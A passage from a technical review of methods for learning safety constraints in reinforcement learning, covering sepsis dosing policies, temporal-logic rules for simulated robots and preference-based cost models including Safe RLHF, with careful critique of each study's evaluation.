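Q is the network's estimate of future reward. The first penalty, which Raghu and colleagues' method already had, discourages implausibly large estimates. V is the recommended dose minus the previous dose. A jump of 0.786 exceeds 0.75 by 0.036, so the penalty is 0.036λ₂, where λ₂ is a fixed weight that the designers choose, not a Lagrange multiplier.

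The modified policy reduced the number of patients with a jump by 77.5%, but the number was still three times as high as under the clinicians. The policy also lost about three quarters of its estimated gain over clinicians. The lost gain may not have been real if it depended on treatments too rare in the records to judge.

Jia and colleagues report results only for the two changes together, so it is hard to tell which one produced the improvement. The penalty may have contributed little. Training adjusts the network in small steps, following the slope of the loss, but a small adjustment usually leaves the top-rated dose unchanged, and V with it. The penalty as written therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere. If their program follows the formula literally, most of the improvement probably came from the new entry in the state.

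The definition is also narrow. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under 0.75, so it incurs no penalty and isn't in the table. A policy could give a trace of the drug for four hours and then jump to the maximum. Jia and colleagues plotted each patient's largest change and found that the modified policy was much smoother overall, so it doesn't seem to have made such jumps on a large scale. But a limit that forbids only one pair of doses doesn't ensure that a policy will avoid other large changes.

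The figure of 2.6% may overstate how often clinicians changed the dose abruptly. Raghu and colleagues recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window. If Jia and colleagues did the same, a nurse who raised the dose in small steps from 0 to 0.8 within one window would count as having made a jump. The figures for the learned policies are hypothetical because the program could only feed them the patients' recorded states, which resulted from the clinicians' doses. If a patient had actually received 0.786, the next state would have been different, and perhaps the next recommendation too.

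A later paper, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and Burden, 2021), turned the check into a procedure. Analysts start with a model of the clinical workflow, use it to identify hazards, and then derive safety requirements for the program. This could catch a missing rule before training, provided someone doing the analysis thinks of the hazard.

### Constraints that depend on the past

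If the state leaves out earlier doses, no cost function c(s, a) can express a limit on how much the dose changes from one step to the next. A dose of 0.5 is a small adjustment for a patient already on 0.45 and a dangerous jump for a patient on nothing, but c must give both the same cost if the patients' states are the same.

Jia and colleagues solved this by putting the relevant piece of history into the state. This works well when the designer knows which piece matters. It wouldn't help with a limit on the total fluid given over two days, for example, unless someone thought to add a running total. Another option is to give the policy the whole history, as *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did with a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the patient at each step. Such a policy can change doses gradually, but its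 training still has to favour gradual changes.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) presents the Constraint Transformer, a method meant to learn the constraint from patients' histories. It infers constraints from demonstrations, as is done for robots and drivers, but its demonstrations are fixed medical records, including those of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by weighing each element against the earlier ones. This one takes a patient's observations and doses so far and assigns a cost to the current decision. A further layer learns how much weight to give each moment in the history.

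The constraint network again needs examples of violations, and the program can't create them by experimenting on patients. A second network therefore learns from the records how treatment tends to proceed and generates simulated sequences that include unsafe decisions. The constraint network learns to assign these sequences a higher cost than the recorded treatments. A policy then trains on the records with this learned cost.

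A generated treatment is labelled unsafe on the assumption that clinicians avoided it for safety reasons, not because a simulated patient died. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* that several constraints can explain the same avoidance. The simulator is also likely to be least accurate for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, which are the ones it has to generate. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their work on robots, where models were trained on safe behaviour, but they could at least count the violations in a simulator afterwards.

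The resulting policy recommended no unsafe vasopressor doses, compared with Jia and colleagues' 7.87%, but its highest dose was only 0.11. More than half of the non-zero doses in Jia and colleagues' data were higher than that. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 can't change the dose by more than 0.11 either, so it would pass any test for large doses or large changes. A policy that never gave the drug would also pass. For a patient in severe shock, withholding a vasopressor may be the greater danger, and a count of unsafe high doses doesn't measure it.

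Other measures in the same study suggest that the constraint was too tight. Of ten policies, this one had the worst doubly robust estimate, which combines a model's predictions with reweighted records to predict how well a policy would do. Its vasopressor doses were also the furthest from the clinicians', even though the method assumes that clinicians know what is safe. The zero is therefore weak evidence that the method learned the right limit.

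### What clinicians did and why they did it

A doctor may withhold a drug because it would be unsafe, because no infusion pump is free, out of habit, or by mistake, and the record looks the same in each case. If a hospital rarely starts vasopressors early because it is short of nurses, an inference method may classify starting them early as unsafe.

The opposite error, allowing a dangerous action, is also possible. Doctors made the forbidden jump with 57 of Jia and colleagues' test patients. Scobee and Sastry's method can forbid only what no demonstration contains, so it would allow the jump. Some of these jumps may have been the right response to an emergency, while others may have been mistakes or artifacts of the four-hour windows.

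The effect of high doses is also hard to judge because doctors give them mainly to very sick patients. In an invented example, a high dose of a vasopressor, compared with a low dose, lowers the death rate from 50% to 45% among severe cases and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones, and the low dose to the rest. Of the 100 patients on the high dose, 37 die, compared with 18 of the 100 on the low dose. The high dose appears to roughly double the risk of death, even though it lowers the risk in both groups.

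A program can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their 48 numbers could distort the results. They also say it might not be advisable to rely on their policy for the sickest patients, for whom it performed worst and there were few records. Those patients are the most likely to need large doses, so evidence is scarcest where a limit on dose matters most. Learning only from survivors wouldn't fix this, since survivors were probably less ill to begin with and received less of the drug.

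*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) answers a critique by Jeter and colleagues that included the chart of a patient whose doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues reply that something outside the data most probably explains this, and that the patient perhaps didn't belong in the training set. They are probably right about the patient, but a program can't tell from the numbers that a record needs such an explanation, and less striking cases will mostly go unnoticed.

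### Agreement with clinicians as a test

Raghu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both tested their policies by checking whether patients did better when the doctor's dose happened to match the recommended one. In Jia and colleagues' data, deaths were lowest where the two doses matched, which they take as a sign that the policy is valid. But this was true of both the first policy and the modified one. A policy with dangerous jumps in 35% of patients did well on this test, so a good result doesn't show that a policy is safe.

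Patients recovering when the doctor and the program agree isn't strong evidence of benefit either, because the two are most likely to agree about easy cases, where both recommend no vasopressor and the patient would have recovered anyway.

A more formal evaluation has a similar weakness. Weighted importance sampling estimates the value of a new policy by giving more weight to the recorded treatments that the policy would likely have chosen. Suppose six mild patients received no drug and all survived, while four severe patients received the drug and two died. The survival rate under the doctors' treatment was 80%. A policy of never giving the drug matches the recorded treatment of only the six mild patients, so its estimated survival rate is 100%.

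Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians, and argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same effect. Komorowski and colleagues agree about the no-drug policy but reply that theirs is very different, since on average it gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. They argue that if the bias towards untreated patients were dominant, the program would mostly recommend no treatment. This answers the extreme version of the objection, but a milder bias could remain. They also accept that little can be inferred where the program and the doctors disagree.

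They also argue that the AI Clinician is safe because it chooses only among treatments doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one. This is a sensible precaution against bizarre doses, but it checks each state separately. Giving no vasopressor may be common in one state and giving a high dose common in another, while switching directly from none to a high dose is rare. A rule about single decisions wouldn't catch the jumps that Jia and colleagues found.

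Their patient simulation has a similar limit. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the true rate of 22.5%, but the simulated patients received the treatments that clinicians tend to give. A model can reproduce the results of ordinary care very well and still be wrong about a treatment that clinicians avoid.

### Later work and the lack of patient trials

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues make a related criticism: methods that only keep a policy's actions close to those of clinicians don't control the states that a series of actions leads to. Their method also constrains the patient's course, and on the MIMIC-III sepsis records they report estimated mortality 78% lower than under clinicians' decisions. An estimate this large should probably make readers more suspicious of the estimating method,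 because differences in how sick patients are can easily distort such comparisons.

Some recent researchers still set the limit by hand. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses a lactate level of 8.5 millimoles per litre as its safety threshold, chosen to be cautious without restricting the policy too much. Lactate is a reasonable warning sign of poor circulation, but limiting it doesn't directly forbid abrupt dose changes, so a designer who wanted gradual dosing would have to add a separate constraint. Benac, Sharma and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, also assume that clinicians are nearly optimal, but use this assumption to learn how patients respond to treatment when the records cover few alternatives.

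Papers now routinely mention the missing rule as a caveat. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from the same kind of records, warns that policies based only on the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly. It also warns that policies may perform worse as standards of treatment change. This applies to learned constraints too, because a limit inferred from a decade of records would include that decade's treatment habits.

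None of the sepsis studies discussed here tested a learned constraint prospectively, meaning on patients treated while the constraint was in use. Jia and colleagues didn't test their hand-written constraint prospectively either, and say that ethical, legal and safety concerns made it infeasible to evaluate their policies on real patients. Lu, Shahn and colleagues describe the same obstacle in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, and instead study how sensitive a learned sepsis policy is to its designers' choices. Komorowski and colleagues call the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses and say it must be tested prospectively before clinical use. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) have since made the AI Clinician the subject of a safety case study in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

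## Simulated robots: a rule's numbers learned alongside the policy

Doctors knew that vasopressor doses should change gradually, but Jia and colleagues had to choose the 0.75 in their penalty themselves. Similarly, engineers often know what kind of rule a robot needs, such as a speed limit or an out-of-bounds area, but not the exact numbers. Yifru and Baheri designed their method for this situation. Somebody supplies a constraint template, which is a rule with blanks for the numbers. A program fills in the blanks to fit trajectories that an expert has labelled safe or unsafe, then trains a policy under the completed rule. The expert labels the new policy's trajectories too, and the program uses them to correct the rule.

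### Scoring a trajectory against a rule

The templates are in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. STL combines comparisons, such as "the speed is above u", using "not", "and" and "or", and it has operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule "never exceed speed u" becomes

G ¬(v > u)

where v is the speed, ¬ means "not" and G means "always".

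Every trajectory has a robustness score for every rule. As *Guided by Stars* (2025) explains, the score measures whether the trajectory satisfies the rule and how strongly it satisfies or violates it. At a single moment, the score for "v is not above u" is the margin u − v. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole trajectory, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

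If u is 3 and a robot's speeds are 2.1, 2.8 and 2.5, the margins are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.2. Only the top speed matters for this rule, so a top speed of 3.4 would give a robustness of −0.4. A negative value means the robot broke the rule.

STL can also express rules about order and timing, such as "wait until the light is green", but Yifru and Baheri use only rules that forbid certain kinds of state. A program can therefore check each state separately. The cost is 1 at any step where the state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.

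### Fit, train, label, repeat

Each round starts by choosing the numbers that best separate the safe trajectories from the unsafe ones. The program minimises this error:

error = ½ × (share of safe trajectories the rule rejects + share of unsafe trajectories the rule accepts)

Suppose three safe trajectories have top speeds of 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1, and three unsafe ones have top speeds of 3.4, 3.8 and 5.0. A limit of 3.0 rejects one of the safe trajectories and a limit of 3.6 accepts one of the unsafe ones, so each has an error of 1/6. A limit of 3.3 makes no mistakes. Averaging the share of safe trajectories rejected and the share of unsafe ones accepted matters when most of the data are safe. If 95 of 100 trajectories were safe, a rule that allowed everything would classify 95% of them correctly, but its error on this measure would be 1/2.

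With one blank, the program could try every plausible value, but 16 blanks have too many combinations. Yifru and Baheri therefore use Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process predicts the error for untried combinations, and the program next tries the one with the largest expected improvement over the best so far. Unlike a bad choice of gains for the quadrotor, a bad guess does no damage at this stage, because the program only compares it with recordings.

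The program then trains a policy under the completed rule, using a Lagrangian method with a threshold of zero. Since costs are never negative, the multiplier never falls. The program then runs the policy 50 times, and the expert labels each trajectory safe only if every state in it is safe. If enough trajectories are safe, the process stops. Otherwise the program adds all 50 to its data and starts another round.

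The new trajectories are useful because a policy trained to maximize reward tends to do the unsafe things that a loose rule allows. In the example above, any limit between 3.1 and 3.4 has an error of zero. Suppose the true limit is 3.21 and the program picks 3.35. A policy that earns reward for speed may then run at 3.3, and the expert will label its trajectories unsafe. In the next round, a limit of 3.35 no longer fits the labels.

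A limit that is too strict is harder to correct than one that is too loose. If the program picks 3.12, the policy stays below it and the expert labels everything safe. The process then stops, and no label shows that the limit is too strict. At the cooling plants, by contrast, engineers found overly strict limits more easily than missing ones.

### Three tasks and the rules it learned

Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the first, a robot earns reward for driving fast round a circle but must stay between two boundaries that cut across it. The positions of the boundaries are the two unknown numbers. In the second, the robot drives to a series of goals among eight round hazards. The template gives the number of hazards and their radius, 0.4, which leaves the 16 coordinates of their centres to learn. In the third, a simulated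 running robot called the Half Cheetah has an unknown speed limit.

Each task started with 10 safe and 10 unsafe trajectories. The process stopped once 90% of a round's trajectories were safe, or 75% for the hazards because there were more numbers to learn. This took an average of 9 rounds (about 450 labels) for the circle, 17 rounds (about 850 labels) for the hazards and 6 rounds (about 300 labels) for the runner.

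Three hundred labels is a lot for learning a single number. If an expert could judge trajectories at any chosen speed, seven labels would narrow a limit between 0 and 10 to an interval of less than 0.1, by halving the range each time. But the program collects only the trajectories its current policy produces, and many of them provide little information about the limit.

Three of the learned numbers are easy to compare with the true ones:

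| Number | True | Learned | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | −1.20 | −0.93 | Forbids a safe strip 0.27 wide |
| Right boundary | 1.0 | 1.064 | Permits an unsafe strip 0.064 wide |
| Speed limit | 3.21 | 3.35 | Permits speeds up to 0.14 too high |

The error on the left is about four times as large as the one on the right, but it only reduces the robot's reward. The smaller error on the right lets the robot break the true rule.

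The template fixes the size of each hazard, so any error in a circle's position both forbids some safe ground and leaves part of the real hazard open to the robot. The learned centres were between 0.03 and 0.60 away from the true ones. In the worst case, the learned circle covers only about a seventh of the real hazard and a neighbouring circle covers a little more, which leaves about four fifths open. Because the rule consists of coordinates, it would be useless if somebody rearranged the hazards.

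Yifru and Baheri also measured how often the learned rules misclassified labelled trajectories. The error was 2.5% for the circle, 5.3% for the hazards and zero for the runner. The runner's learned speed limit is wrong, so zero error is possible only if no test trajectory had a top speed between the learned and true limits. A policy that runs at 3.3 would break the true limit without breaking the learned one.

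This is a general problem for rules learned from labelled trajectories, because each new policy produces different ones. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) combines the learning of STL formulas with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for calibrating the uncertainty of predictions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies the case where new trajectories have a different distribution from the old ones. These techniques could help an engineer judge when to stop trusting a learned rule, although a policy that seeks out the rule's gaps is a particularly hard case.

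### Which rule the costs refer to

Yifru and Baheri compared their method with training under no rule and under the true rule. The table gives the cost per episode at the end of training, averaged over three runs, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | No rule | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 390.3 (111.3) | 1.41 (54.90) | 8.39 (57.02) |
| Hazards | 48.8 (28.2) | 4.9 (11.5) | 24.3 (16.5) |
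| Runner | 957.6 (10,371.1) | 1.67 (2,676.1) | 0.62 (2,114.7) |

They conclude that their method "closely mirrors" training with the true rule, which seems too generous. On the circle, the method removed about 98% of the violations seen without a rule, but still had six times as many as training with the true rule. On the hazards, it removed only half of the violations and had five times as many as training with the true rule. They also report zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks, but none of the averages in the table is zero.

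The costs in the table may not all count violations of the same rule. During training, their method assigned costs according to the learned rule, while the comparison method used the true one. The figures come from the end of training, so the last column most likely counts violations of the learned rule. The first column must use another rule, presumably the true one, because training without a rule had no costs of its own.

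If that is right, we can't conclude from the runner's cost of 0.62 that it was safer than the policy with a cost of 1.67. The learned speed limit is looser, so measuring the runner against the true limit would give a cost of 0.62 or more. The runner also earned less reward than the policy trained under the true rule, although a looser limit can't lower the best achievable reward. Some of the difference between the two policies must therefore come from training.

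For the circle, the cost of 8.39 doesn't support the claim of near-equal performance, whether it counts violations of the learned rule or the true one. If it counts violations of the learned rule, the policy often broke even the rule it was trained on. The true cost could then be higher or lower than 8.39, because the figure would include steps in the safe strip on the left that the learned rule forbids and leave out steps in the unsafe strip on the right that it allows. If it counts violations of the true rule, the policy was much less safe than the one it is supposed to match.

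Yifru and Baheri also report that the final policies produced about as many safe trajectories as policies trained with the true rule. This could be consistent with the higher costs if a few trajectories account for most of the violations. For example, if a tenth of the circle trajectories were unsafe, an average cost of 8.39 would mean an average of about 84 unsafe steps per unsafe trajectory.

### What the experiments leave out

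The program can only fill in blanks that somebody has put in the template. If there were a ninth hazard, the program could not add a ninth circle, but the expert would keep labelling trajectories through that hazard as unsafe, and the process might never reach its target of 75%. That would at least be a sign to the designer that something was wrong with the template, whereas a cost function that omits vases gives no such sign. The experiments don't test this, because the templates always had the same form as the true rules. Some other methods avoid templates by training a neural network on people's judgements.

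A program also took the place of a human expert, labelling each trajectory by computing its robustness under the true rule. Yifru and Baheri explain that they did this for speed and because they had no experts in these tasks, and that the learning algorithm never had access to the true rule. This is a reasonable way to test the algorithm, but it assumes labels without mistakes. A person watching a robot run would struggle to tell a speed of 3.2 from one of 3.3. At a minute per trajectory, a person would also need about 14 hours to provide 850 labels.

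The stopping rule allows a good deal of unsafe behaviour. A round of 50 trajectories passes with up to 5 unsafe ones in the circle and runner tasks, and up to 12 in the hazard task. A less safe policy can also pass by luck. A policy that is safe 85% of the time has about a 22% chance of producing at least 45 safe trajectories out of 50. If the program trained five such policies in a row, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one passed. A fresh batch of trajectories, labelled only after the process had stopped, would give a fairer estimate of the policy's safety. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

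The method doesn't guarantee safe learning, and on a physical robot each violation could be a collision. Every round before the last has to fail the test, which on the circle means at least 6 unsafe trajectories out of 50. Nine rounds therefore include at least 48 unsafe trajectories before the final batch, and 17 rounds on the hazards include at least 208. These counts exclude the 10 unsafe trajectories that the method needs at the start and any violations during training, which lasted at least a million steps per policy.

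*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) addresses this last problem by enforcing STL rules throughout training, partly because violations can interrupt learning and require people to intervene. But its rules have to be known in advance. Combined with Yifru and Baheri's method, it would enforce the numbers the program had learned so far, so the runner could still reach 3.35.

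### Learning the form of the rule

An earlier version of the method, in Yifru and Baheri's *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used no template. Instead, a genetic algorithm searched for the form of the rule as well as its numbers. The algorithm starts with a population of random STL formulas and scores each one on how many trajectories it classifies correctly and how much the average robustness differs between the safe and unsafe groups. It then discards the lower-scoring half, alters and recombines the rest, and repeats.

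This freedom required much more data and a simpler environment. The program started with 1,000 labelled trajectories instead of 20, and the agent moved on grids of between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 squares. The agent had to reach a certain square under a time constraint, and the program was given neither the square nor the constraint. A trajectory counted as safe only if it also reached that square, so the learned formula described the whole task, and the formula's robustness score served as the reward.

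The share of unsafe trajectories fell from 73.2% in the first batch to 1.2% in the last on the smallest grid, and from 91.4% to 11.1% on the largest. The learned formulas misclassified about 2% of trajectories on the smallest grid and 6% on the largest. A program again supplied the labels after each round.

The 2023 paper also claims to prove that the rule and the policy converge together. Its argument shows, under further assumptions, that each converges if the other already has. This doesn't establish that either converges when both start out wrong, which is the situation the method is for.

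*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses neither a template nor labels. It learns from expert demonstrations, alternating between a rule and a policy as inverse constrained reinforcement learning does, but its rule is a temporal-logic formula instead of a neural network. A genetic algorithm searches for a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many trajectories from earlier policies as possible. A formula that rejects 80 of 100 such trajectories scores 0.8, but it scores 0 if it also rejects even one demonstration, so one careless demonstration could eliminate the correct rule. The algorithm also favours short formulas, because a long enough one could fit almost anything.

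Many of these rules depend on the past. In one task, a robot must always avoid red regions, and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. The program therefore adds to the state a record of the robot's progress through the formula. This record serves the same purpose as the previous dose in Jia and colleagues' sepsis policy, but the program derives it from the rule, so nobody has to think of adding it.

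For this task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red, and more than 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a formula with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Among trajectories that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule. The figure was 18.5% for a task in which the robot had to visit red, green and blue in that order.

Testing only trajectories that obey the learned rule usefully separates mistakes in the rule from a policy's failure to follow it. In a task where a gripper had to insert a peg into a shallow hole, 11.2% of the trajectories that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one. When Cho and colleagues trained policies for new hole angles and counted all their trajectories, 63.3% broke the true rule. Most of those violations therefore probably came from policies failing to follow the learned rule. Cho and colleagues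 partly blame the Lagrangian training, which can allow violations when they increase reward, and note that a single violating step makes the whole trajectory count as a violation. The costs that Yifru and Baheri report combine both kinds of failure.

They also used the learned rule on a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes at three new angles. Training on the arm took four hours and at most 10,000 steps for each angle. They report that the gripper kept stable contact during the insertions, but give no violation rate.

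Cho and colleagues' method can build a rule in almost any form, but only from the measurements it receives, and they chose measurements relevant to the true rules. In the navigation tasks, these included the distance to the nearest region of each colour.

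## Simulated robots and a language model: constraints learned from comparisons

Yifru and Baheri's program needed a template for the form of the constraint, and for some constraints nobody can supply one. Passengers may not know whether a drive felt dangerous because of its braking, its cornering or its distance from other cars, but they can usually tell which of two drives felt more dangerous. With enough of these comparisons, a program can train a neural network to estimate how unsafe each state and action is, without a template.

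### Choosing the safer run

Most methods turn comparisons into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let C(τ) be the learned cost of a trajectory τ, added up over its steps. The model assumes that an evaluator judges τ₁ safer than τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ safer than τ₂) = σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability is 50% if the two costs are equal, 73% if τ₂'s cost is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network to make the evaluator's actual answers as probable as possible.

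Only differences matter in this formula, so adding 5 to every trajectory's cost would fit the answers equally well. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether the safer of two runs was safe enough. To fix the zero point, the evaluator also labels each trajectory safe or unsafe. The model treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero:

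P(τ is unsafe) = σ(C(τ))

A trajectory with a learned cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with a cost of −1 has a 27% chance. The threshold is now zero, so nobody has to specify one.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers of language models already used comparisons to learn rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices and train the language model to earn more of that reward. But a single reward mixes different qualities. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

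In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a cost model. A Lagrangian method then used both models to train Alpaca-7B, a language model that had given harmful responses to about half of the test prompts before this training.

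Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the model's responses harmful at the start, and 2.45% after three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training data. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and found that adjusting the weight during training gave a better balance than any of the fixed weights.

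They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting loophole "safety compensation". If half of a model's responses have a cost of −3 and the other half have a cost of 2, the average is −0.5, so the model meets the limit even though half of its responses are unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model started in roughly this position, and further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

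The comparisons can also conflict with the labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the cost model may give a safe response a positive cost just because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response, and gives an example with five responses.

### Labels for parts of a run

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) returned to robots in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, using labels instead of comparisons. In their method, RLSF, the program divides a run into segments, and an evaluator watches each segment and labels it unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program then learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state and action, given a threshold that the designer already knows.

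To do this, it copies each segment's label to every step in the segment and checks which label a step receives more often. If a robot passes through a harmless doorway in 30 segments that also contain a collision and in 20 that don't, the doorway gets a cost of 1. A collision never occurs in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. With correct labels and enough data, the method can overestimate costs but not underestimate them, so a policy that meets the limit on learned cost also meets the limit on true cost.

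Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but require more labels. On two groups of navigation tasks called Goal and Push, where collisions are brief, Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments. The simplest robot on Goal required nearly 8 million labels, one for each step of about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps. No person could provide that many, so a script with access to the true cost generated them. The robot earned an average reward of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, within its limit of 40. The best run with known costs reached a reward of 26.16.

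Chirra and colleagues also reused the learned costs to train a four-legged robot on the same task. It earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.31, while training with the true costs gave a reward of 1.45 at a cost of 40.86. This somewhat supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a cost function can carry over from one job to another, although only the robot changed here.

### A few very bad runs

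Bradley–Terry costs can rank trajectories correctly and still have the wrong size, like the halved costs of the two routes. Li and colleagues argue that for robots the learned costs tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. A robot that has just hit one obstacle is often still surrounded by others, so collisions come in series. Most runs have a low cost, but a few have a very high one and can raise the average a lot. The standard model tends to learn costs that are spread evenly around their average, without this long tail.

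For example, suppose the limit is 20 and a policy's cost is 10 in nine runs and 150 in the tenth. The average is 24, so the policy is over the limit. Suppose the network learns a cost of −0.5 for each of the nine runs and 4 for the tenth. These learned costs rank the tenth run correctly and have the right sign for all ten runs, but their average is −0.05, so the policy passes.

The true cost of the bad run is 130 above the limit, and the other runs are 10 below it. To keep this ratio of 13 to 1, the network would have to give the bad run a cost of 6.5. Training does little to push the cost that high, because at a cost of 4 the model already gives the correct label a probability of 98%, and a cost of 6.5 would only raise this to 99.8%.

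### The dead zone

For an unsafe trajectory, the standard training loss is −log σ(C). Li and colleagues replace it with

−log σ(C − δ)

where δ is a positive number, and they leave the loss for safe trajectories unchanged. The network now has to push unsafe trajectories above δ, not just above zero, to fit their labels well. They call the gap between 0 and δ a dead zone. At a learned cost of 1, a dead zone of 1 makes the upward push on the cost nearly twice as strong (0.5 instead of 0.27). In the ten-run example, the bad run would need a cost of 5 to fit its label as well as it did at 4. The average then rises to 0.05, and the policy no longer passes.

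Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of every unsafe trajectory, and describe this as recovering the long tail. But the proof covers only the loss from the safety labels, and it treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number, although a real network computes all the costs from the same parameters. It also doesn't show that the costs rise by the right amount. The same δ applies to a trajectory with a cost of 21 and to one with a cost of 150, so the loss doesn't measure how long the tail is.

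Their full method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), first trains the cost network on 18,000 recorded comparisons, then collects another 2,000 while the policy trains. During this second stage, it also adjusts δ until the share of runs with a positive learned cost matches the share that the evaluator labels unsafe. This adjustment can correct a cost model that flags too few runs, but it doesn't measure how bad the flagged runs are.

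Another term in the loss encourages the network to spread out the costs it assigns, because nearly equal costs give the policy little guidance. On Goal, this term raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4 with almost no change in cost. When the term's weight was ten times as large, the reward fell to 6.5.

### Results on six robot tasks

Li and colleagues compared four ways to train a policy. One used the true costs, and the other three used costs learned with the standard Bradley–Terry model, RLSF and PbCRL, respectively. In three of the six tasks, the robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, it had to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons without hitting anything. The table gives the average true cost over five training runs, with the average reward in brackets.

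| Task (limit) | True costs known | Standard model | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (5) | 4.82 (2,619) | 5.58 (2,494) | 3.26 (2,084) | 4.66 (2,367) |
| Walker (5) | 4.88 (3,057) | 4.91 (2,807) | 3.66 (2,415) | 4.62 (2,659) |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 (5,876) | 5.89 (5,948) | 4.05 (4,816) | 4.85 (5,247) |
| Goal (20) | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 8.20 (5.78) | 18.50 (23.41) |
| Push (35) | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 20.05 (1.07) | 34.86 (3.20) |
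| Button (40) | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 4.26 (−2.01) | 37.51 (8.73) |

The standard model's policies exceeded the limit on every task except Walker. On Goal, the true cost was 35% over the limit, but the average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at its limit of zero. Measuring how accurately the learned costs classified runs would not have revealed the problem. On Button, the standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL 80%, but the standard model's policy had a true cost of 50.78, compared with 37.51 for PbCRL's.

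PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six tasks, whereas even the policies trained with the true costs slightly exceeded it on three. The evidence that PbCRL outperforms the standard model is much stronger on the navigation tasks than on the speed-limit tasks, where the two differ by about one unit of cost or less and results varied at least that much between training runs. PbCRL's policies also gave up some reward. On Push, they earned a third less than the policies trained with the true costs.

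RLSF did far worse here than in Chirra and colleagues' own tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback on longer segments, which the method is known to handle badly. All the methods that learned costs had the same budget of 20,000 queries, and labelling every step would have used that up in 20 runs. At the end of training on Goal, RLSF's learned cost was 89.52, while its true cost was 8.20. RLSF compares its learned cost with the true limit of 20, so the policy still appeared to be far over the limit. The Lagrange multiplier would have kept rising, as it does when no policy can satisfy the constraint, which probably explains the lost reward. The comparison shows that RLSF is a poor choice when labels are scarce, but not that it fails with the detailed labels used in Chirra and colleagues' tests.

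### How wide the dead zone should be

The benefit depends on the choice of δ. Li and colleagues tried four values for the first stage of training:

| δ | Goal, limit 20: true cost (reward) | Push, limit 35: true cost (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 (24.55) | 42.50 (4.15) |
| 0.1 | 27.46 (24.79) | 40.26 (3.81) |
| 1 | 18.50 (23.41) | 34.86 (3.20) |
| 2 | 16.49 (22.51) | 30.91 (2.96) |

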